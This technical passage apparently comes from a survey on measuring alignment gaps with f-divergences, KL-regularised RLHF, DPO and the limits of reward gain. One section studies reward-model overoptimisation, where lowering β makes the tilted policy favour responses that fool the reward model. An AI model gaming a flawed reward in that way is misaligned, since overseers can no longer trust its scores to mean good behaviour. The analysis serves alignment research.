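Reverse KL can depend too heavily on a tiny probability in the ideal policy, which nobody can measure and which a developer may have chosen almost arbitrarily. If the ideal policy gives a harmful response once in a million tries instead of once in a thousand, and the harmful model stays the same, reverse KL rises from 0.832 to 2.14 even though the model is no more dangerous. Total variation stays at 0.19, and forward KL moves only from 0.210 to 0.217.

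### What happens when models minimise these divergences

Go and colleagues tested the effect of these differences by training language models to match a target distribution while minimising forward KL, reverse KL, total variation or Jensen-Shannon. Most of the experiments used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. The models that minimised reverse KL scored highest on the desired property but produced less varied text. Minimising forward KL had the opposite effect, and Jensen-Shannon fell in between. These results are expected when a model cannot match its target exactly. Reverse KL heavily penalises producing text that is rare under the target, so the model produces a narrow range of text that is common under it. Forward KL heavily penalises omitting anything the target contains, so the model produces a wider range of text, including some that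 is rare under the target.

In a task that rewarded positive sentiment, the model optimised for reverse KL had by far the lowest reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. Reducing one divergence therefore does not always reduce the others.

In another set of tasks, the target was the pretrained model's own distribution restricted to texts containing a particular word, which is the conditioned policy of the previous section. The rarest word, "Wikileaks", appeared in about 8 texts per million, so at the start of training forward KL was log(1/0.000008), or about 11.7, and chi-squared was about 125,000. On these tasks, models trained to minimise forward KL ended with a higher forward KL than models trained to minimise other divergences. Go and colleagues suspect that noise was responsible. When training minimises forward KL, the signal from each sampled text is its density ratio,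 which can be enormous, so a few samples dominate the update. Forward KL's unbounded penalty for neglected responses is therefore useful for measuring the gap but can be a poor training signal. When training keeps a divergence as a penalty alongside a reward, the choice of divergence also changes the target.

### Total variation as a limit on harm

Total variation gives no special weight to either fault, but it limits harm in the same way as it limits regret. Let h(y) be any score for how harmful a response is, with values between 0 and 1. Then

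average of h under π_ref − average of h under π* ≤ TV(π*, π_ref).

The left side is the sum over all responses of (π_ref(y) − π*(y)) · h(y). It is largest when h is 1 wherever π_ref exceeds π* and 0 everywhere else. Its value is then exactly the total variation, so no smaller limit holds for every score. Swapping the policies gives the same limit in the other direction.

*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) defines total variation as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions whose highest and lowest values are at most 1 apart.

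If a harmful response scores 1 and the others score 0, the harmful model has an average harm of 0.190 and the ideal policy 0.001, a difference of exactly 0.189. The bland model has the same average harm as the ideal policy, so the limit of 0.189 is true but uninformative. The bland model would reach that limit only if the score counted an adequate answer as maximally harmful. Total variation is therefore a worst case over every possible way of scoring harm, including absurd ones.

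Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, applies this kind of limit to safety audits. Many audits score a fixed set of responses collected in advance, such as the pairs in a preference dataset, while users see responses that the model writes. Razeghi bounds the difference in average loss between the two by 2 · L_max · TV, where L_max is the largest possible loss. The factor of 2 is needed only when losses can range from −L_max to L_max. If they lie between 0 and L_max, dividing them by L_max gives a score between 0 and 1, so the argument above gives a bound of L_max · TV. With this tighter bound and a total variation of 0.3, an audit that finds harm in 1% of the collected responses is compatible with harm in up to 31% of the model's own.

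### Pinsker's inequality

A guarantee about harm can also start from a KL divergence, because Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on total variation:

TV(π*, π_ref) ≤ √(KL(π*‖π_ref)/2).

The proof first reduces all responses to two categories, those with w above 1 and those with w of 1 or less. This leaves total variation unchanged, since the difference in probability for the first category is already the whole of it, and by the data-processing inequality KL cannot increase. If p and q are the probabilities of the first category under π* and π_ref, it remains to show that

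p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)².

Both sides are zero at q = p. The derivative of the left side minus the right side with respect to q is (q − p) · (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the difference falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. Its minimum, at q = p, is therefore zero.

Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality also holds with KL(π_ref‖π*), and the smaller KL gives the tighter bound. For the bland model, forward KL gives a bound of 0.461 and reverse KL gives 0.300. For the harmful model, forward KL gives 0.324 and reverse KL gives 0.645. The true total variation is 0.189 in both cases. These bounds are loose, but Sason and Verdú note that the constant 1/2 in the inequality cannot be improved.

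Pinsker's inequality becomes useless once KL exceeds 2, because its limit on total variation is then above 1, the largest value total variation can take. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), always gives a limit below 1 and is tighter than Pinsker's once KL exceeds about 1.59. But for the single ideal 200-token answer in the previous section, whose forward KL is 21, that limit is 0.9999999996, which is hardly more useful than Pinsker's.

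Total variation gives no general upper bound on forward KL. If the ideal policy gives some response once in a thousand tries and the reference policy never does, total variation can be as low as 0.001 while forward KL is infinite. Sason and Verdú report an exception for a finite set of responses, where KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ 4 · TV²/π_min and π_min is the smallest probability that π_ref gives to any response. For the bland model this bound is 143, while the true forward KL is 0.425. For a real language model π_min is extremely small, which makes the bound very loose. A small chi-squared does guarantee a small forward KL, because KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref)), and a small forward KL in turn guarantees a small total variation.

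### Rare failures over many queries

Over a million queries, a total variation of 0.001 is compatible with a thousand more harmful responses than the ideal policy would give. Even at a total variation of one in a million, the model may give one extra harmful response on average, and if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is then about 63%.

Deriving the guarantee from a KL divergence through Pinsker's inequality weakens it further. A KL divergence of 0.01 gives a total variation of at most 0.071, which allows up to about 70,700 extra harmful responses per million. To guarantee no more than one extra per million this way, the KL divergence would have to be at most 2 × 10⁻¹².

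Much of this weakness comes from the square root, which ignores that the ideal policy almost never does harm. Grouping responses as harmful or harmless gives tighter limits. If the ideal policy never gives a harmful response and π_ref does so with probability b, then forward KL is at least log(1/(1 − b)), so b is at most 1 − exp(−KL). With a forward KL of 0.01, π_ref gives at most 9,950 harmful responses per million on average.

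Reverse KL gives an even better limit. An inequality from Sason and Verdú states, in the present notation, that for any set S of responses and any M > 1,

π_ref(S) ≤ M · π*(S) + c_M · KL(π_ref‖π*),

where c_M is a constant that depends only on M and falls as M grows. It is about 0.80 for M = 2 and 0.154 for M = 100. Suppose the ideal policy does harm once in a million tries and reverse KL is 0.01. With M = 100, the probability of harm under π_ref is at most 0.0001 + 0.00154, or about 1,640 per million. So for the same KL value of 0.01, the maximum number of harmful responses per million is about 70,700, 9,950 or 1,640, depending on the direction of the KL and the inequality.

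These are upper limits, and a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 may do no harm if it differs from the ideal policy only in wording.

### Differences in style and differences in harm

If the harmful response in the example were instead an answer in bullet points, and every probability stayed the same, the ideal policy would use bullet points in 0.1% of its answers and the model would use them in 19%. Every f-divergence between the two would be the same as for the harmful model, because an f-divergence depends only on density ratios.

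Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, make a similar objection about single words. In their example, models answer "What is in this image?" about a picture of a small cat. The reference model mostly outputs "cat", one trained model outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". Jensen-Shannon gives the same distance for both trained models, and KL is infinite for both.

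Their alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other, given a chosen cost c(y, y′) for turning response y into response y′. If turning an adequate response into an excellent one costs 1 and turning it into a harmful one costs 100, the bland model is 0.189 from the ideal policy and the harmful model is 18.9 from it. If every change costs 1, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. In dialogue training experiments with Gemma-2B, a small model, Na and colleagues found that a Wasserstein penalty gave better responses than KL or other f-divergences.

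A defender of f-divergences can reply that the ideal policy already accounts for harm. If the developers don't mind bullet points, the ideal policy should use them as often as the model does, so using them doesn't increase the divergence. Conditioning the reference policy on acceptable responses produces such an ideal policy, because the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is then the same for every acceptable response. This reply fully answers the bullet-point example. A difference in style increases the divergence only if the developers have written a style preference into π*, perhaps without meaning to.

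Degrees of harm are harder to capture. Suppose a model gives an acceptable response with probability 0.99 and a dangerous one with probability 0.01. The ideal is the tilted policy with β = 1, and the acceptable response has a true reward of 0. The table shows what happens as the dangerous response gets worse.

| True reward of the dangerous response | TV | Forward KL | Chi-squared, χ²(π*‖π_ref) | Reverse KL |
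|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| −10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| −100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

At a reward of −10, the ideal policy cuts the probability of the dangerous response by a factor of more than 20,000, so w is almost zero. Making the response ten times worse pushes w even closer to zero, but the response can contribute no more than 0.01 × f(0) to a divergence with a finite f(0). Total variation, forward KL and chi-squared therefore penalise a seriously misleading answer and a lethal one almost equally. Reverse KL distinguishes them because −log w grows in proportion to the loss of reward.

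So the reply succeeds for degrees of harm only if f(0) is infinite and the ideal policy gives every harmful response some probability. If a hard filter removes harmful responses from the ideal policy, reverse KL is infinite both for a model that sometimes gives a rude answer and for one that sometimes explains how to make a nerve agent, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

The reply also depends on developers being able to say what the ideal probabilities are. Razeghi argues that stated principles often don't determine them, citing work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that the principles either conflict or are indecisive in a large share of the preference data used for alignment. For example, a model could respond to a vague request by asking for clarification, giving a tentative answer or refusing, and "be helpful" and "avoid harm" don't determine how often it should do each. Two teams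 that agree on every principle could therefore write down different ideal policies and report different gaps for the same model.

The Wasserstein distance still requires this judgement, because someone must choose how far apart every pair of responses is instead of choosing a probability for every response. Similarity of meaning is not a safe basis for that choice, since "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly the same sentence, but for some drugs the second dose is fatal. Na and colleagues also note that computing the exact Wasserstein distance requires solving an optimisation problem that quickly becomes intractable as the number of outcomes grows, so they compare distributions over the next token and use an approximation.

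A simpler remedy is to report the average severity of harm next to the divergence. This requires a severity score for each response but no judgement about the ideal mix of styles. If a harmful response scores 100 and the other two score 0, the harmful model averages 19, while the bland model and the ideal policy both average 0.1.

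## How the gap relates to KL-regularised alignment objectives

A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback has already chosen an ideal policy, often without writing it down. The usual training objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. As noted earlier, the tilted policy maximises this objective. When it serves as the ideal policy, β converts both KL divergences between it and the reference policy into amounts of reward.

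Without the penalty, the optimum would be the first of the ideal policies described earlier, which puts all probability on the highest-reward response. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this result distribution collapse. They list earlier work that found less fluent and less varied text after training to maximise reward alone, in tasks from translation to code generation. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

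### Deriving the optimum

Take one prompt and any reward function r. The tilted policy is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)).

So the reward of a response is a constant plus β times the logarithm of its density ratio. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z + β · E_π[log(π*/π_ref)] − β · E_π[log(π/π_ref)]
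= β log Z − β · E_π[log(π/π*)]
= β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The reference policy cancels between the two logarithms in the first line. β log Z does not depend on π, and KL(π‖π*) is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy π* is the only maximiser of J, and J(π*) = β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for any β, and Korbak and colleagues derive the same equivalence for β = 1.

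The identity holds for every policy, so a partially trained policy π falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly β · KL(π‖π*).

The derivation holds for both the learned proxy r̂ and the true reward r*, but the optimum is an ideal policy only for r*.

### Three results about the gap

Setting π = π_ref makes the penalty zero, so J(π_ref) is the reference policy's average reward. The identity then gives

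β · KL(π_ref‖π*) = J(π*) − J(π_ref).

Reverse KL, multiplied by β, is therefore the reference policy's shortfall on the training objective.

Setting π = π* and using the definition of J gives

β · KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_π*[r] − J(π*).

Forward KL is the amount of divergence that the optimal policy spends, and β converts it into the reward that the penalty takes back.

Adding the two equations removes J(π*):

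E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β · [KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)].

The main theorem of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, Apple, 2026) is that the reward gained by full alignment is β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the ideal and reference policies. This sum, called the Jeffreys divergence, is itself an f-divergence with generator (t − 1) log t. The theorem requires the averages involved to be finite but makes no assumption about how rewards are distributed.

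### A binary reward

Suppose a response is either good, with reward 1, or bad, with reward 0, and the reference policy gives a good response 10% of the time. Choose β so that exp(1/β) = 9, which makes β = 1/log 9 = 0.455. Then

Z = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8,

and the tilted policy gives a good response with probability 0.9/1.8 = 50%. The density ratio is 5 for good responses and 0.556 for bad ones, so the two divergences are:

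- Forward KL: 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log 0.556 = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511.
- Reverse KL: −0.1 log 5 − 0.9 log 0.556 = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368.

The two KL divergences, 0.511 and 0.368, sum to 0.879, and 0.455 × 0.879 = 0.40, the rise in average reward from 0.1 to 0.5. The penalty offsets 0.455 × 0.511 = 0.232 of this gain. The remaining 0.455 × 0.368 = 0.168 is the increase in J, from 0.1 to 0.268.

The same arithmetic for other values of β gives:

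| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Good responses from π* | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| 0.455 | 9 | 50% | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94.3% | 1.96 | 2.26 | 0.843 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 6.70 | 0.900 |

As β falls, forward KL levels off at log 10 = 2.30, its value for a policy that gives only good responses. Reverse KL keeps growing because the tilted policy gives bad responses less and less often, while the reference policy still gives them 90% of the time.

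A developer who has one aligned model can obtain the tilted policy for any other β without retraining. Liu, Guo and colleagues prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) that the optimum for penalty weight β/λ is the reference policy multiplied by w^λ and normalised, where w is the density ratio for weight β. In the example, λ = 2 squares the ratios, which are 5 for good responses and 0.556 for bad ones. Good responses then have weight 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 and bad ones 0.9 × 0.309 = 0.278, so 90% of responses are good. Normalising over whole responses is intractable, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time. This is an approximation, and it doubles the computation needed to generate text.

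One example of the effect uses a 7-billion-parameter model asked how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, which is the reference policy, the model gives instructions. At λ = 1/6 its response includes a statement that it does not condone crime but still gives an overview, and at λ = 1 the response is strong advice against the idea. At λ = 10 the response still contains a warning, but the text starts to lose coherence.

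### A gap that shrinks when the penalty grows

The three-response example showed that a developer can shrink the gap by raising β, and the formulas above give the exact rates. With respect to 1/β, reverse KL grows at a rate equal to the reward gain, and forward KL grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π* divided by β. Neither rate is negative, so raising β always shrinks both divergences, or leaves them unchanged if all rewards are equal. For large β, both divergences are close to Var(r)/(2β²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under π_ref, and they approach zero as β goes to infinity.

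The π* that maximises a KL-regularised objective depends on the reference policy, because the penalty pulls it towards π_ref. The gap therefore measures how far π_ref is from a compromise between the reward and the model's existing behaviour, rather than from how the model ought to behave.

The circularity also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose three reference policies give good responses 0.1%, 10% and 90% of the time, and each has its own tilted policy with β = 0.455. The last column instead compares all three with one fixed policy that gives good responses half the time. All the policies have the same distribution within the good responses and the same distribution within the bad ones.

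| Good responses from π_ref | Good responses from its own tilted policy | Forward KL to its own tilted policy | Forward KL to the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.012 | 2.76 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 0.066 | 0.511 |

The model that is almost always wrong has the smallest gap to its own ideal. Its tilted policy can raise the probability of a good response by at most a factor of exp(1/β) = 9, so even the ideal version of this model fails 99% of the time. Measured against the fixed policy, this model's gap is the largest, as it should be. But the gap to the fixed policy is the same for the model that is right 90% of the time and the one that is right 10% of the time, because both are equally far from 50%.

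Gaps to a tilted policy are therefore safe to compare only between policies that share the same target. When a developer trains several models from one starting model with one β, ordering them by KL(π‖π*) gives the same ranking as the objective. If two laboratories each measure a gap using their own starting model, the targets differ and the gaps are not safe to compare.

### How far to trust the reward

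A defender of the tilted policy can reply that the compromise is deliberate. Developers do not know the true reward, so they use β to set how much an imperfect estimate of it can override what the model learned from its training data.

Korbak and colleagues give this reply a precise form by reading the whole training objective as Bayesian inference, with the same prior and evidence as in Faria and Smith's derivation of the tilted policy. To make the evidence exp(r/β) a probability, subtract the largest reward from every reward, so that none is above zero, and imagine an event that occurs with probability exp(r(y)/β) when the model gives response y. We can think of it as a judge accepting the response. In the binary example, the judge accepts every good response and one bad response in nine. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an accepted response is good:

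0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9) = 0.5.

With β = 10, the judge would accept about 90% of the bad responses, so acceptance would hardly change the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes using a weak penalty as treating the reward as close to absolute truth, and using a strong one as making a modest update.

This reading fixes β when r(y) is the log-probability that y is inoffensive, because β = 1 then makes the tilted policy exactly the reference policy conditioned on being inoffensive. Most learned rewards have no established probabilistic meaning like this, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

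An example with a flawed reward model shows why some distrust of the reward is sensible. Suppose the reference policy gives good responses 10% of the time, ordinary bad ones 89% of the time, and bad ones that the reward model overrates 1% of the time. The reward model scores good responses 1, ordinary bad ones 0, and overrated ones 2.

| β | Good responses | Responses that fool the reward model |
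|---|---|---|
| No tilting | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.455 | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 93.3% |

As β decreases, tilting first raises the share of good responses, to a maximum of 34.6% at β of about 0.446, and then lowers it. At β = 0.2 the result is worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation study with a similar pattern, in which human ratings of the summaries rose as the model moved away from its starting point and then fell as it overfitted the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the reward model's error on each response enters the loss of true reward through exp((r̂ − r*)/β), so the same error does more damage when β is small.

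Averaging the scores of n independently trained reward models also reduces the loss at a rate of 1/√n. The proof assumes that the errors average to zero across training runs. If every reward model overrates the same responses, those errors would not average out.

The reply justifies β as a training setting, but not the tilted policy as a definition of how the model ought to behave. In the example, the best available compromise fools the reward model almost as often as it gives a good response, so it is not an ideal policy. When the ideal policy is defined from the true reward r*, distrust of r̂ is also no reason for a large β, because there is no reward error to guard against.

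A KL penalty can still be justified in that case because the reference policy captures qualities the reward leaves out, such as natural variety in wording. Until someone can write a reward that includes them, staying near a model trained on human text is a reasonable substitute.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. KL(π‖π*) measures only the second kind of alignment failure.

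### Training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without first building a separate reward model, but it aims at the same optimum. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, describe DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback as maximising an implicit or explicit reward minus the same KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues describe DPO as approximating the tilted policy. If the penalty is another f-divergence, a different function of the reward replaces the exponential.

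The link follows from the logarithmic form of the tilted policy. For two responses to the same prompt, the term β log Z cancels:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · [log w(y₁) − log w(y₂)].

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preferences, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))). DPO replaces the reward difference in this formula with the right-hand side above, computed from the density ratios of the policy being trained, and adjusts the policy until the formula fits the recorded choices. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the data cover all responses, and the network can represent any distribution, then DPO produces π*, and the three results about the gap hold for the reward implied by people's choices.

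This gives β a natural scale. In the binary example, the rewards differ by 1, so people prefer the good response 73% of the time, or odds of 2.72 to 1. With β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of a good response by the same 2.72. With β = 0.455, it multiplies them by 9, a much stronger preference than people expressed. A β above 1 weakens their preference.

Preference comparisons may not determine the target policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider raters who compare refusals only with refusals and helpful answers only with helpful answers. Adding a constant to the reward of every helpful answer then doesn't change how well the reward fits the data, but each constant gives a different tilted policy. DPO fits the same comparisons, so with such data its target, and therefore the gap, is undefined.

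### The square-root limit on reward gain

The identity for J also limits how much reward any policy can gain for a given divergence from the reference. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, a paper whose later version is by Mroueh and Nitsure, shows that

E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π‖π_ref)),

provided that the rewards of the reference policy's responses are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ². This condition means that the rewards have no heavier tails than a normal distribution with variance σ². Formally, if m is the reference policy's average reward, then log E_π_ref[exp(t(r − m))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every number t.

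The proof needs only the fact that J(π) ≤ β log Z for every policy π and every positive β. Moving the penalty to the other side and subtracting m gives

E_π[r] − m ≤ β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_π_ref[exp((r − m)/β)].

The sub-Gaussian condition with t = 1/β bounds the last term by σ²/(2β). Since β is a free parameter in the proof, we can choose the value that minimises the bound, β = σ/√(2 · KL(π‖π_ref)). Both terms then equal half of the square root above.

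Any reward between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with σ² = 1/4. In the binary example with β = 0.455, this gives a limit of √(0.511/2) = 0.505, compared with a true gain of 0.40. For a reward that equals 1 10% of the time, the smallest valid σ² is about 0.182, which lowers the limit to 0.431. Mroueh also gives a version that uses the other KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), and the spread of rewards under π instead of π_ref. For the tilted policy in the example, the limit from that version is 0.429.

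The limit depends on the reference policy and the reward, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. Mroueh points out that only a reference policy with heavier-tailed rewards can raise it. If the tails are sub-gamma, somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian, the limit gains an extra term proportional to KL(π‖π_ref). If the tails are so heavy that the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, no such limit holds. The tail condition has to be assumed, because the final layer of a typical reward model can output any number.

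Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate their result when they present it as disproving the belief that the gain scales with the square root of KL. Their exact theorem, in which the gain is β times the sum of two KL divergences, agrees with the square-root formula √(2 · Var(r) · KL) when rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed. If the rewards have variance σ², tilting shifts their average by σ²/β, and both KL divergences equal σ²/(2β²). The theorem then gives a gain of β × σ²/β² = σ²/β, and the square-root formula gives √(2σ² × σ²/(2β²)) = σ²/β. The formula is also accurate for other reward distributions with light enough tails when β is large, because both divergences then approach Var(r)/(2β²). The theorem adds the exact gain when rewards are far from normal and the policy has moved a long way.

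Bai and colleagues (2022) found that during training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π_ref). Korbak and colleagues said the Bayesian view had yet to account for this. A tilted policy with nearly normally distributed rewards would behave this way, which may explain the observation. But the explanation is incomplete, since a model part-way through training need not be a tilted policy.

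### How close real methods come to the limit

For each value of β, the tilted policy has the highest average reward of all policies with the same KL divergence from π_ref. Plotting its reward gain against that divergence for every β gives a frontier that no policy can exceed. The slope at each point is β, the rate at which the maximum reward increases with KL. If a policy π has the same KL from the reference as π*, its average reward is lower by exactly β · KL(π‖π*), because the two KL penalties cancel.

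To draw the frontier without training anything, Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy. The tilted policy's average reward is the average of w · r under π_ref, and w averages 1, so

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = E_π_ref[w · r] − E_π_ref[w] · E_π_ref[r] = Cov_π_ref(r, w).

In the binary example this is 0.1 × 5 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.40. Both w and r can be estimated from the reference policy's responses. In the experiments, 10,000 responses were drawn for each prompt, and the estimated frontier was compared with Best-of-N, for N up to 10,000, and with two reinforcement-learning methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

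One task was to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The other was to summarise Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. The table lists each method's largest reward gain within the range of KL values that the frontier covers.

| Method | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
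| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The best trained models reached about 75% of the limit on safety. On summarisation, GRPO reached 73% and PPO 55%, though the PPO run was too noisy for the main comparison. Best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier at every value of KL.

The binary example helps explain the result for Best-of-N. When there are only two reward values, selecting the best of N draws changes how often the policy gives a good response but not the proportions among the good responses or among the bad ones, so Best-of-N is exactly a tilted policy. It gives a good response 47% of the time with 6 draws and 52% with 7, and the rate for the β = 0.455 policy lies between these. With many distinct reward values, Best-of-N is no longer exactly tilted, so the experiments were needed to show how close it stays.

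The near-equality of the largest gains is weaker evidence than the agreement at smaller values of KL. A frontier estimated from 10,000 draws cannot reach a KL above log 10,000 = 9.21, and near that limit the estimated optimum returns the best of the 10,000 draws, as Best-of-10,000 does. On the safety task, the estimated frontier ends at a KL of 9.14. At smaller values of KL, the estimated optimum and Best-of-N weight the draws differently.

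Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement-learning methods have a structural limitation. Their sweeps covered 13 to 15 runs per method and task on two small models. These runs show that the two methods can fall well short of the frontier, but not that better-tuned training of a larger model would. The frontier is also defined for the learned reward r̂, which the experiments used for both selection and scoring, so a method on the frontier may still be far from the best true reward.

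## How other regularisers change the ideal policy

The exponential in the tilted policy comes from using KL(π‖π_ref) as the penalty. A developer who keeps the same reward but penalises a different f-divergence gets a different ideal policy. Some researchers have tried other penalties to get more varied responses, and others to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward model.

### Measures, penalties and losses

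A divergence can serve as a measure, a penalty or a loss in alignment. As a measure, D_f(π*‖π_ref) compares two fixed policies. As a penalty, in the objective E_π[r] − β · D_f(π‖π_ref), it helps determine which policy is optimal. As a loss, D_f(π‖p) trains a model π towards a target p chosen beforehand.

The effect of changing f depends on whether f defines the measure, the penalty or the loss. A different measure gives a different number for the same two policies, and a different penalty changes the target policy p. Changing the loss does not change p because, as Go and colleagues point out, every divergence reaches its minimum of zero at p if the network can represent p. The loss affects only the course of training and the errors that remain when the network cannot represent p or training stops early.

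Findings about a divergence used as a loss therefore do not carry over to its use as a penalty. For example, an experiment showing that the loss KL(p‖π) produces more varied text than the loss KL(π‖p) would not establish that the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) produces more varied text than the penalty KL(π‖π_ref). The loss compares the model π with the target p, under which good responses are already common. The penalty compares π with the reference policy π_ref, under which good responses may be rare, so it discourages any change from the model's earlier behaviour, including its bad responses.

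Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses a KL divergence in two of these roles. The penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), and training on the full objective minimises the loss KL(π‖π*), where π* is the tilted policy.

### The optimum for any generator

For one prompt, let v(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the density ratio of a candidate policy. The objective becomes

Σ_y π_ref(y) · [v(y) · r(y) − β · f(v(y))].

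The ratios cannot be negative, and they must average 1 under π_ref. To enforce the average, charge a price λ for each unit of probability. We can then treat each response separately and choose the v ≥ 0 that maximises

v · (r − λ) − β · f(v).

Because f is convex, this expression rises while β · f′(v) is below r − λ and falls afterwards. The best ratio is therefore the point where the two are equal:

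w(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).

If the expression is already decreasing at v = 0, the best ratio is 0 and the optimal policy never gives that response. For a strictly convex f, raising λ lowers every positive ratio, so exactly one value of λ makes the ratios average 1.

Wang and colleagues first write this optimum with a constant Z(x) dividing the ratio, as in the tilted policy. That version works only for KL(π‖π_ref), because only an exponential turns subtracting λ into division. Their later formula keeps λ inside the inverse and holds in general.

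The formula gives these shapes for smooth generators:

| Penalty | f′(t) | Ratio w as a function of the reward r |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | log t + 1 | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| χ²(π‖π_ref) | 2(t − 1) | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or 0 if that is negative |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | −1/t | β/(λ − r), with λ above every reward |
| JS(π, π_ref) | log(2t/(1 + t)) | 1/(2 exp((λ − r)/β) − 1) |

The ratio of the ideal policy to the reference policy is exponential in the reward for KL(π‖π_ref), linear for chi-squared and hyperbolic for KL(π_ref‖π). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the hyperbolic form, and adds that λ has no explicit formula because it depends on the whole distribution of rewards.

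Total variation has a kink, but its ideal policy can still be derived directly. Moving probability δ from response y to the best response increases average reward by δ · (r_max − r(y)) and the penalty by βδ, so it improves the objective only if y scores more than β below the best. The ideal policy therefore moves all the probability on such responses to the best response and leaves the probability of every other response unchanged.

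If β is larger than the range of the rewards, an E_M penalty caps the ratio of the policy to π_ref at M, because raising any ratio above M adds more penalty than reward. The optimal policy gives the highest-scoring responses M times their probability under π_ref until the total probability reaches one, so it samples from the best 1/M of the reference policy's responses.

The table below applies these formulas to the three-response example, with rewards of 1 for the clear answer, 0.5 for the muddled one and 0 for the wrong one. For every divergence except total variation, the β in the table makes the optimal policy give the clear answer half the time.

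| Penalty | β | Clear | Muddled | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| χ²(π‖π_ref) | 0.067 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.31 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| JS(π, π_ref) | 0.83 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.44 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| TV(π, π_ref) | 0.75 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

KL(π_ref‖π) grows without limit as the probability of any response that the reference policy gives approaches zero, so a fifth of the ideal policy's responses are still wrong. The chi-squared penalty is limited for dropping a response but steep for concentrating probability on one, so the ideal policy never gives the wrong answer. Under total variation, the share of clear answers in this example jumps from 10% to 60% and then to 100% as β falls, so the ideal policy cannot give the clear answer exactly half the time.

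The value of β differs by a factor of 12 between the Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared rows, so experiments that change the divergence but keep β fixed also change the strength of the penalty.

### Rare responses with high rewards

The previous section showed that a model that almost never gives a good response can have a tiny gap to its own tilted policy. The table below shows how often the optimal policy gives a good response in that example under other penalties, with the same β of 0.455 and rewards of 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

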